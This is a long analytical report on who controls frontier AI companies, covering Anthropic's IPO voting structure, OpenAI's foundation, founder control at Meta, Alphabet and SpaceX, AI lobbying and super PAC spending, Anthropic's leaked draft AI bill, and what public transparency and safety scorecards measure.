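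**Enforcing the mission.** Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue directors for neglecting that balance, but the public cannot. In a private company, shareholders must hold at least 2 percent of the stock to sue, which would be $30 billion worth at Anthropic's expected value. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough. Going public therefore makes it much easier for shareholders to sue over the mission. Winning would still be hard, because the law protects almost any balance chosen by informed directors who have no personal interest in the decision.

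### What became checkable on 26 October

Anthropic gave regulators a confidential draft of its filing on 1 June and announced this at the time (Anthropic, 2026). AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* noted on 6 September that the founders' voting terms were not yet in any public document. That month The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported the plan, citing two unnamed people. Reuters then described a copy of the draft in an article that The Straits Times ran as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Both reports were right about the founders' extra votes, but readers could not check this for themselves when the reports came out.

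After 26 October, anyone could read the 50.1 percent figure, the deadlock rule and the 90-day rule in the company's own words. The filing's exhibits, which are mostly contracts, added facts that no outsider could have worked out. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists a 12 percent cap on Amazon's stake, Google's right to tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and Dario Amodei's power to vote the shares of two charities. Votes are only part of control. Google's shares in Anthropic generally carry no vote, but its ability to hold back $30 billion still gives it influence over the company.

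A company that never sells shares to the public doesn't have to publish any of this.

### OpenAI's foundation and two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit is still at the top of its corporate structure. In October 2025 it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI first had to satisfy those of California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. After the change, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 percent of the corporation's shares, slightly less than Microsoft.

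The conditions did more for the foundation's control than its shares did:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.
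- OpenAI must tell Delaware's attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

On paper, OpenAI's arrangement is stronger than Anthropic's in one respect, because public officials can go to court to enforce it. Its weakness is the overlap between the two boards. When the restructuring took effect, everyone on the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. The foundation can remove the company's directors, but at that point its board would mostly have been voting to remove its own members.

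### Founders' votes at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX use an older method, which is to give some shares extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds more than half of Meta's votes with less than 15 percent of its shares. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold slightly more than half of the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. Each holds roughly a quarter, so neither can win a vote alone. SpaceX gave Elon Musk supervoting shares before it went public in June 2026, and those shares give him control of xAI.

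| Company | Who elects the board | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who can change the arrangement | Who can enforce a mission beyond profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms of the October 2026 filing) | The trust elects a majority, and the founders' share in effect decides the rest | The board | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust, on thezvi's reading | Shareholders in court, and the trust through its directors |
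| OpenAI (terms of October 2025) | The foundation | The board, whose members the foundation can replace | The foundation, within the attorneys general's conditions | The foundation and the attorneys general |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | A board that Zuckerberg can replace | Zuckerberg | Nobody, as it has no such legal duty |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they agree | A board that Page and Brin can replace | Page and Brin, if they agree | Nobody, as it has no such legal duty |
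| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Musk | A board that Musk can replace | Musk | Nobody, as it has no such legal duty |

The control claim is true of Meta and SpaceX by any reasonable threshold, since at each company one man can outvote everyone else and no one can remove him against his will. Alphabet comes close, although its board could dismiss its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, at any time. Anthropic and OpenAI are harder to classify because bodies that the chief executive does not formally control hold some of the power.

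xAI shows how easily a mission can disappear. It started in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and gave up that status in May 2024. The change became widely known only in August 2025.

Founders also control companies outside AI. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Ritter also found that shares in technology companies with several classes had beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, so investors have not obviously suffered, though other people may have. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. It had resisted for years when activist shareholders tried to raise the subject at its annual meetings, and those shareholders could never have forced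 a change with Zuckerberg's votes against them.

### What a legal document cannot show

In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its clear legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own staff put pressure on the directors. Altman was back five days after his dismissal, and two of the directors who had fired him resigned, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts. Someone who had read OpenAI's charter beforehand would have been right that the board could remove the chief executive but wrong about who was in charge.

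Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that weekend that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Its new structure makes that more plausible, though perhaps not in the sense he meant, because Anthropic's staff and founders together could override the trust by voting. They would not need pressure from outside the rules, which OpenAI's staff used to override their board.

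Nvidia, a more recent case, has one class of stock. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, owned less than 4 percent of it in 2025, so on paper the board could replace him. Huang resigned in November 2026 over an undisclosed relationship, and the board reinstated him within days. The Business Times' *Nvidia delays quarterly filing, admits management failings* reports that his later testimony to Congress raised questions about whether the directors had given in to pressure from President Trump.

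These cases suggest that share structures alone can't test the control claim. A board that has never sacked anyone can still be a real accountability forum in Bovens's sense, but outsiders can't tell from a charter whether the board's unused powers would work in practice. They would need to see board minutes, votes in which directors overruled management, or a product that the board delayed. No frontier AI company routinely publishes this evidence, so outside scorecards such as the Future of Life Institute's governance grades have to work without it.

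A stock-market listing does provide one useful signal, because a listed American company must disclose within days that a director has resigned over a disagreement about how the company operates. Once Anthropic is listed, this rule will cover its directors but not the trustees, who are not directors.

### The Oversight Board's three requirements

Yoshino and Lemos propose that AI companies create independent bodies to review their decisions. Under their proposal, each body must have members from many parts of the world, secure funding and control over its own membership. It must judge the company by standards that the company cannot rewrite when convenient. It must also publish its decisions with reasons, and the company must respond to them.

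The two authors recommend something close to their own institution, so their enthusiasm should be discounted somewhat. But the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review decisions about what people may post, has issued more than 200 decisions, and Meta is bound by its orders to restore or remove content. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75 percent of its more than 300 recommendations in whole or in part. These powers do not give the Board control of Meta itself, since it has no say in who becomes a director or when the company releases an AI model.

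Anthropic's trust does fairly well on independence. The trustees elect their own successors and, according to The Information, receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year but no shares. They serve one-year terms, but Yoshino and Lemos want fixed, staggered terms that end early only for cause. All four current trustees are prominent in American institutions, which falls short of global representation. OpenAI's foundation had a more basic problem in October 2025 because it shared nearly all its directors with the company it oversees. At Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, directors keep their seats only as long as the controlling founders want them to.

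OpenAI does best on outside standards, because it cannot drop the attorneys general's conditions by itself. Anthropic's legal charter includes its public purpose, but the wording is broad enough to justify most decisions. Anthropic also wrote and published its own "constitution" of principles for Claude, and Yoshino and Lemos repeat a colleague's criticism that it has no enforcement provisions.

No company in the table meets the requirement to publish reasoned decisions about its AI. Anthropic announces whom its trust has appointed. The trust could also explain, without revealing trade secrets, why it chose a director or left a board seat empty for months.

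### How far to trust a securities filing

Securities filings are better evidence than blog posts because investors can sue a company, its directors and its underwriters over false statements in them. But no regulator vouches for the contents. The cover of Anthropic's filing carries the standard warning that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

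Company filings can be late or unreliable. According to AskTraders' *Nvidia Delays Report Over Control Weaknesses*, Nvidia told the SEC on 4 December 2026 that its quarterly report would be late and that investors should no longer rely on management's conclusion that the company's internal controls were effective as of January, or on the matching report by its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). Internal controls are the procedures meant to catch errors and misconduct before they reach the accounts.

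The failure began with senior managers who, Nvidia wrote, had not disclosed relationships that could create conflicts of interest, although its code required them to. Huang told senators that he had not told the board about his affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that American officials have investigated over chips reaching China. HeadTopics' *Nvidia Discloses Material Weaknesses in Controls Amid Jensen Huang Scandal*, an aggregator's summary, adds that staff had complained about another executive through an internal hotline and that nobody passed the complaints to the right senior people. PwC was therefore judging controls that lacked their most important information.

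Nvidia said that the weaknesses had not caused any misstatement in its published results. That is reassuring about revenue, though its board is still investigating and the company is re-examining certain shipments in Taiwan. Nvidia's disclosures about China may be less reliable. Linford (2026) notes in *Nvidia's sign-offs give way to evidence anyone can check* that California's attorney general subpoenaed the company in November over whether it had misled investors about chips reaching China.

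The system deserves credit for a correction, since Nvidia publicly withdrew the statements within a year in a notice that its finance chief signed. But the withdrawal followed press reports and a Senate hearing, and PwC had missed the problem despite long-established standards and access to the company's records. Auditors of AI companies' safety claims do not yet reliably have either.

The parts of Anthropic's filing that matter most for control are less exposed to this kind of failure. The charter gives a share 50.1 percent of the vote, so an executive's failure to disclose something cannot make that figure wrong. The filing's description of the trustees as "financially disinterested" could more easily be wrong. If a trustee had a private tie to the company or one of its investors, outsiders would probably learn of it only if the trustee reported it, and that reporting step failed at Nvidia.

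## How much do AI companies shape the rules that bind them?

Companies have to record who controls them, but there is no such requirement for influence over a law. The public records relevant to the claim that AI companies shape the rules that bind them mostly show what the companies pay lobbyists and what they and their backers spend on elections. It is much harder to tell whether that spending changed anything.

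The extreme form of influence is regulatory capture, in which an industry dominates the officials or legislators meant to oversee it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) uses the economist George Stigler's version of the idea, in which industries usually acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. It argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

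People accuse AI companies of regulatory capture both for opposing regulation and for supporting it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (quoted in *A deal not worth making*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer). A test of the claim therefore has to compare the specific rule a company asked for with the rule it got, because looking at its general attitude to regulation isn't enough.

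### What lobbying reports show

US law requires companies that lobby the federal government to report every quarter how much they spent, which bills and subjects they raised, and which chambers of Congress or agencies they contacted. Nvidia reported $2.15 million for July to September 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each was a record for the company. Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology firm, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

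Adding the first-half figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* gives nine-month lobbying totals of $5.64 million for Anthropic and $3.75 million for OpenAI. Full-year totals don't exist yet because fourth-quarter reports are not due until January 2027. Anthropic's nine-month total is about $4 per $1 million of its expected stock-market value.

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog, found in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61 percent more on lobbying than in the same quarter of 2025. It put their combined spending at about $7.5 million, but the three companies' own reports add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting, since Nvidia used a tax-law definition of lobbying and the other two used the one in the lobbying statute. The different definitions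 make it hard to compare Nvidia exactly with the others, but they don't explain why there are two totals for the same three companies. POGO may have added the reports of outside lobbying firms, whose fees a company's own total normally already includes.

Besides money, another measure is the number of lobbyists. Issue One, which campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter, or about three for every five members of Congress.

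Lobbying reports list the subjects a company lobbied on but not the positions it took. Anthropic's latest report lists AI provisions in a children's online safety bill, export controls, and a bill to make data-centre developers pay for their electricity, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. Readers can't tell from these entries whether the company wanted a bill to pass, a limitation that Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) warns about. OpenAI's report, for example, lists antitrust protection for companies that share information with rivals, but not the terms OpenAI wanted.

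### What the records leave out

Federal reports do not cover lobbying in the states, which have passed most of the AI laws. Anthropic has spent at least $90,000 in the past year promoting data-centre development in California, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

Lobbying reports also miss a lot of contact between executives and politicians, because an executive who only occasionally talks to officials generally doesn't have to register as a lobbyist. On 29 September, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta agreed at the White House to regulate themselves through internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. President Trump called the deal "morally binding", Infobae reports. The meeting was probably the quarter's most important policy event for these companies, but lobbying reports don't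 have to describe what anyone offered or asked for there.

The European Union's Transparency Register is better on meetings than American lobbying reports, which name the agency or chamber but not the official. Lobbyists generally have to register before they can meet senior EU officials, and European commissioners, their advisers and top civil servants publish lists of the lobbyists they have met. The American system is better on lobbying spending because it requires a figure every quarter, while companies in the EU register give a yearly estimate within a range. Neither system requires lobbyists to publish the draft text they hand to an official.

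Companies can also influence policy through experts. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined a 2024 article that called for more evidence before governments committed to strict regulation. Five of its seventeen authors had for-profit affiliations that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president for AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. The article's argument may still be right, but readers could not take those interests into account.

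A paper at the 2026 ACM FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing sorts industry influence into 27 types. The classification can help researchers decide where to look for influence, but it can't show how well each type works. That would require comparing cases where companies tried and failed with cases where they succeeded.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied influence at an early stage, when senators were still learning what AI was. She analysed six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Leach found that they used accounts of AI's past and future to argue for some kinds of regulation and to dismiss others as anything from infeasible to anti-American.

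The witness count is stronger evidence than the sorting of testimony into themes, because anyone can check the count against the public record. Leach is a firm critic of the industry, and another reader might choose different themes. A witness from industry can also be a critic of it, and one of the six hearings was about the perspectives of insiders. The study covers who attended the hearings and how they talked. To show influence, it would also have to examine what the senators later proposed and compare this with the proposals of senators who heard other witnesses.

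### The rival election groups

Much more money went into the November 2026 midterm elections than into lobbying. Most of the election money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but politically active nonprofits usually don't have to.

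Two networks dominated the AI spending. Leading the Future wants a single, light federal framework in place of state rules, and Public First wants stricter oversight. The totals in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published shortly after the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
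|---|---|---|
| Best-known backers | OpenAI president Greg Brockman; investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, through a nonprofit; Dario Amodei |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The filings account for only about $35 million of Leading the Future's total. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports $27.38 million in spending on primaries. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an analysis by The Intercept, reports $7.4 million on general-election races by 26 October. Either the network spent about $19 million more around the last week of the campaign, or the total includes money that did not directly support or oppose candidates.

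Headlines often use bigger numbers that measure something else. Leading the Future's $125 million is the amount it raised, not the amount it spent. The $180 million in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) is the amount AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors. The Center wants tighter limits on such money.

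Some of the money is hard to trace even with the filings. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s* reports that the network also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which opposes state-level regulation.

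Scripps News reported in *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* that Public First's nonprofit arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its gift on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, since a gift that pays for other work can free up the nonprofit's remaining money for elections.

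Neither network's total includes Elon Musk's spending. NDTV Profit reports that he put more than $445 million into the election, nearly four times as much as both networks combined. His reasons probably had little to do with AI policy, but leaving him out understates how much AI company owners spend on politics. Federal totals also exclude the $65 million that Meta planned to put into two groups for state-level contests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

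### Why a win does not prove that money won it

The Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district attracted more of the networks' money than any other race. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had written New York's AI regulation law. According to NDTV Profit, Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Sledge counted a slightly lower total of $21.3 million from FEC records. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June.

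NDTV Profit suggests that Lasher's win may have been Leading the Future's highest-profile achievement. But the side with nearly twice as much money lost. Attack ads may work better, dollar for dollar, than supportive ones, or Lasher may have been on course to win before anyone bought an ad. Polls from before and after the ads began would help show which explanation is right. A better test would have been for a group to choose at random which neighbourhoods got its ads and then compare the votes.

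Another problem with Leading the Future's record of 41 wins in 48 races is that the network picked the races, and many of its candidates were running in safe seats. If 40 of the 48 would have won without help, the network's money gained it only one seat, but its success rate would still be 85 percent. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that Trump had already endorsed two of the next three candidates the network planned to support. Estimating the effect of the money would require comparing the network's candidates with similar ones it did not fund, in similar districts and with similar endorsements.

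The same caution applies to national figures. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), which uses FEC filings up to 13 November, found that the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races. However, only 44 percent of the outside money in general elections went to the winning side. In decided races, all of the spending by WinSenate, a Democratic group, backed winners, compared with 3 percent for SLF PAC, its Republican counterpart. The two groups spend in similar ways on similar contests, so the gap mostly reflects a good year for Democrats.

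Leading the Future modelled itself on the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, which spent heavily in 2024 to punish opponents and reward allies in both parties. Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor, wrote in October 2025 that the evidence that Fairshake swung elections was weak and that its influence was arguably mostly marketing. The 2026 results give his doubts some support. PaidForPolitics found that Defend American Jobs, a crypto group, spent $72.5 million in decided general-election races and that only 22 percent of it backed winners, though the group favours Republicans and the year was unfavourable to them.

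A reputation for winning elections could still affect the law, because legislators who believe it may avoid annoying the industry even if its spending has not changed any election result. A test would need to compare how the same legislators voted on AI before and after they faced the threat of that spending. Comparing funded legislators with others would not isolate the effect, because groups tend to fund people who already agree with them.

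The ads make election results an even worse guide to what voters think about AI, because Leading the Future's strategy was to discuss whatever would appeal to voters, even if that meant not mentioning AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns. She found one that praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", and another that called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future's network backed both men.

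After the Bores race, the industry became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races, and campaign-finance experts told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote major AI laws in Colorado and California, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help. Their wins count against the idea that the industry can keep its critics out of office, but Anthropic, which would have to obey the laws that the two men write, provided part of Public First's money.

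### The bill that Anthropic circulated privately

Anthropic has often supported regulation that its rivals opposed. In 2025 it lobbied members of Congress against a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*). In June 2026 it wrote that without a strong federal law "states should retain full authority to legislate".

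On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately showing congressional offices its own draft AI bill, and Anthropic confirmed it that day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft would require developers to test their models, publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department and paid by the companies, would periodically assess the developers and their models. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

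The dispute was mostly about who could stop a dangerous model. Under the draft, the government could do so only on these terms:

- The model must pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.
- The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.
- The Commerce Secretary must personally approve the case and take it to one federal court in Washington, and no other federal agency may halt a model.
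- The government must prove that nothing less restrictive would work, and the judge owes no deference to its view.
- An order lapses after 45 days unless the government proves the whole case again.

The last two come from Rob Wiblin's reading of the draft. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, doubts that a credible 10 percent chance of human extinction within a year would qualify, because the draft requires a harm to be "present or impending".

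The draft would also override state rules on published safety plans, independent evaluations and incident reports, including most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. One clause lists the states' power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but the leaked text does not connect that clause to the part that overrides state law. Wiblin argues that states would keep this power under the text as written, but he sees no reason for the clause unless Anthropic meant to take the power away.

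He thinks this leaves a single point of failure, because if the Commerce Secretary did nothing, nobody else could go to court under the new law. He suggested letting state attorneys general bring cases too. He also argued that giving the federal government sole power over AI companies would be dangerous in itself, since it already controls the military and the intelligence agencies. Mother Jones objected that the threshold was too high and excluded harms such as AI-powered fraud.

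Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" and credited the company with proposing more than other frontier developers had. He still considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced that summer that would give regulators much more power to write rules and a stronger emergency shutdown power. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Bullock in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, was much harsher. He thought Anthropic was more worried about the government enforcing rules against it than about the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone.

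Anthropic had reasons for that worry. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Bullock and Wiblin both accept that a company might reasonably want a judge between itself and a hostile administration. That concern doesn't justify overriding state law, though, because leaving power with the states would also protect Anthropic from the White House.

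Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He wrote that policymakers had asked what the company's published proposals would look like as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the text with a few offices already working on the subject. He said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He also said that any override of state law should be narrow and that the draft left alone state laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability.

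Cimino promised to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. The critics wanted more, and Wiblin points out that Anthropic had not offered to let states halt training or deployment themselves. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, but he attributed the problem to communication.

### What the leak made testable

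Before the leak, outsiders could compare Anthropic's public statements only with the subjects listed in its lobbying reports. The leak let them see what the company had asked for in private. The June statement accepts that Congress may override state law in exchange for a strong federal law, so the draft contradicts it only if the federal law on offer is weak. Bullock's comparison with the FRONTIER Act suggests that Anthropic was asking for less than what was already before Congress.

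Researchers can also use the text to measure Anthropic's influence. If Congress passes an AI law, they can look for Anthropic's wording in it, though some matches would be weak evidence. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion match language in California law, so another drafter could easily choose them independently. A 45-day limit on stop orders, or a rule that only the Commerce Secretary may go to one court in Washington, would be much stronger evidence, especially if earlier versions of the bill lacked them and no other group had asked for them.

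Anthropic has promised a rewrite. If it asks for something different in the next draft, and that draft stays private, researchers will be comparing the law with a request the company no longer makes.

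## What do public scorecards of AI companies measure?

AI companies publish a lot by choice, and researchers regularly score them on it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 13 companies disclose about their main models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, had seven outside experts grade nine companies on safety for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Neither index was designed to test claims about power, but some of their indicators are relevant to those claims.

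### How the transparency index works

A foundation model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini, is a general-purpose model that many products can build on. The researchers score each company's flagship model on 100 yes-or-no indicators, with one point for each yes. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, including data, labour and computing power. Thirty cover the model itself, including its risks and how the company releases it. The other 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and which uses the company forbids.

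Wan and colleagues asked each of 23 companies for a report on all 100 indicators. The reports could include unpublished facts. Seven companies agreed. The team wrote reports on six others, including Anthropic and xAI, from websites, technical papers and regulatory filings, and used an AI agent to look for information the team had missed. Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part, so they have no score.

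Two researchers independently scored every indicator. They agreed 89 percent of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. Each company then saw its draft scores and had a week to respond. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

A company can also earn a point without revealing the fact in question if it says that it lacks the information and names the supplier that has it. It generally earns the point, too, if it says clearly that a contract forbids disclosure. A developer whose cloud contract keeps its energy use secret can therefore score as well as one that publishes the figure.

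### The December 2025 results

The 13 companies averaged about 40 points, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

Companies disclosed least about these subjects:

- the size and content of their training data (15 percent of the available points, on average);
- how much people use the models, and for what (25 percent);
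- computing power and its environmental effects (26 percent);
- who uses the models and through which products (29 percent).

Anthropic and OpenAI earned none of the nine points for computing, Google and xAI earned one each, and Meta earned two. No company published detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model.

IBM's score shows that near-complete disclosure is possible, but it doesn't show that a frontier company could do the same without much harm to its business. IBM put the total cost of its model at $10 million, so it had far less to protect. Google told the researchers that computing figures, combined with other details, could reveal trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. Anthropic repeated a single sentence about competitive advantage for 27 indicators. Google's reason is plausible for exact computing figures but much weaker for usage.

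### How much of the fall is real?

Much of the fall came from a change in the set of companies scored. The average for the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by only five or six points. Among them, Mistral, a French developer, lost 37 points, Meta lost 29 and OpenAI lost 14, but IBM gained 31 and Writer, which sells models to businesses, gained 16. The four companies new to the index (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, which pulled the overall average down much further.

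The indicators also changed. Fifty-five are new, 36 are altered, and only nine are identical. The researchers deliberately made some of them harder to satisfy. In 2024 a developer could earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company that published the same things in both years could therefore have lost points. To find out how many, someone would have to score the 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators.

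Some of the decline in transparency is real under any criteria. OpenAI named Microsoft's Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta stopped disclosing how many chips it trained on, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing the size of its training data. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 percent, according to Stanford CRFM's results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The title of Stanford HAI's announcement of the results, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), is therefore right about the direction, but the fall in the average score exaggerates the decline.

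No newer edition seems to have appeared by 13 October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported these scores as the latest. The scores cover the flagship models of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which their developers have since replaced.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute published the Summer 2026 edition of its index in July. Its staff collected evidence until 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They used public sources and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies returned. The reviewers read this evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged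 the six domain results.

The highest overall grade was a C+, for Anthropic. The table compares the two scorecards for the companies that matter most here.

| Company | Transparency index, December 2025 (out of 100) | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Its governance and accountability grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Not graded | Not graded |
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ | B |
| Google (DeepMind) | 41 | C | C- |
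| OpenAI | 35 | C | C |
| DeepSeek | 32 | F | F |
| Meta | 31 | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | D- | D- |
| Mistral | 18 | F | F |
| xAI | 14 | F | F |

The two scorecards rank the five American frontier companies in almost the same order. This agreement only weakly confirms the ranking, because both scorecards rely heavily on what companies choose to publish.

Governance and accountability has four indicators, and three of them concern whistleblowing: whether the company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated employees who spoke up. Only the fourth, "Company Structure & Mandate", concerns who controls the company. For it, reviewers received several paragraphs about Anthropic and OpenAI, but Meta's whole entry was "For-profit company", and Google DeepMind's added only that it is part of Google. Neither entry mentioned that founders hold most of the votes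 at both Meta and Google. Reviewers may have known this already, but a governance grade is a poor guide to claims about who controls a company if the evidence behind it leaves out voting power.

Anthropic's B also predates its October stock-market filing, so it doesn't take its founders' extra votes into account.

### Do companies keep their promises?

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test products for safety before release, secure their models and earn public trust. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the companies had kept these promises. They found the least evidence for the promise to protect model weights from theft. Of the 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024, 11 had published nothing about it.

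A year later, Wan and colleagues found that eight of their 13 companies disclosed how they guard against theft of their model weights, partly because the index had prompted new disclosures. The comparison is rough because the two groups of companies differ. More importantly, neither study tested anyone's security. By publishing a single page, a company could have gone from no evidence to good evidence, whether it had protected its weights all along or was exaggerating.

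The 2026 evidence on promises is clearer because the companies changed their promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all pledged to pause if their models approached specified danger thresholds, and the reviewers found that all four had weakened or dropped those pledges. Anthropic, for example, replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's policy now lets it adjust its safety requirements in response to rivals' behaviour. A pledge that depends on rivals constrains a company much less, though one argument for such changes is that a company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead.

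This finding is stronger than any of the grades because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones. It shows that the companies could rewrite their own standards, which is a problem for accountability, but not that any company passed a threshold at which it had promised to stop. The consequences were bad grades and press coverage such as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Reputational damage can count as a consequence in Bovens's definition of accountability, but it did not prevent these changes.

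### Can a company raise its score without changing its conduct?

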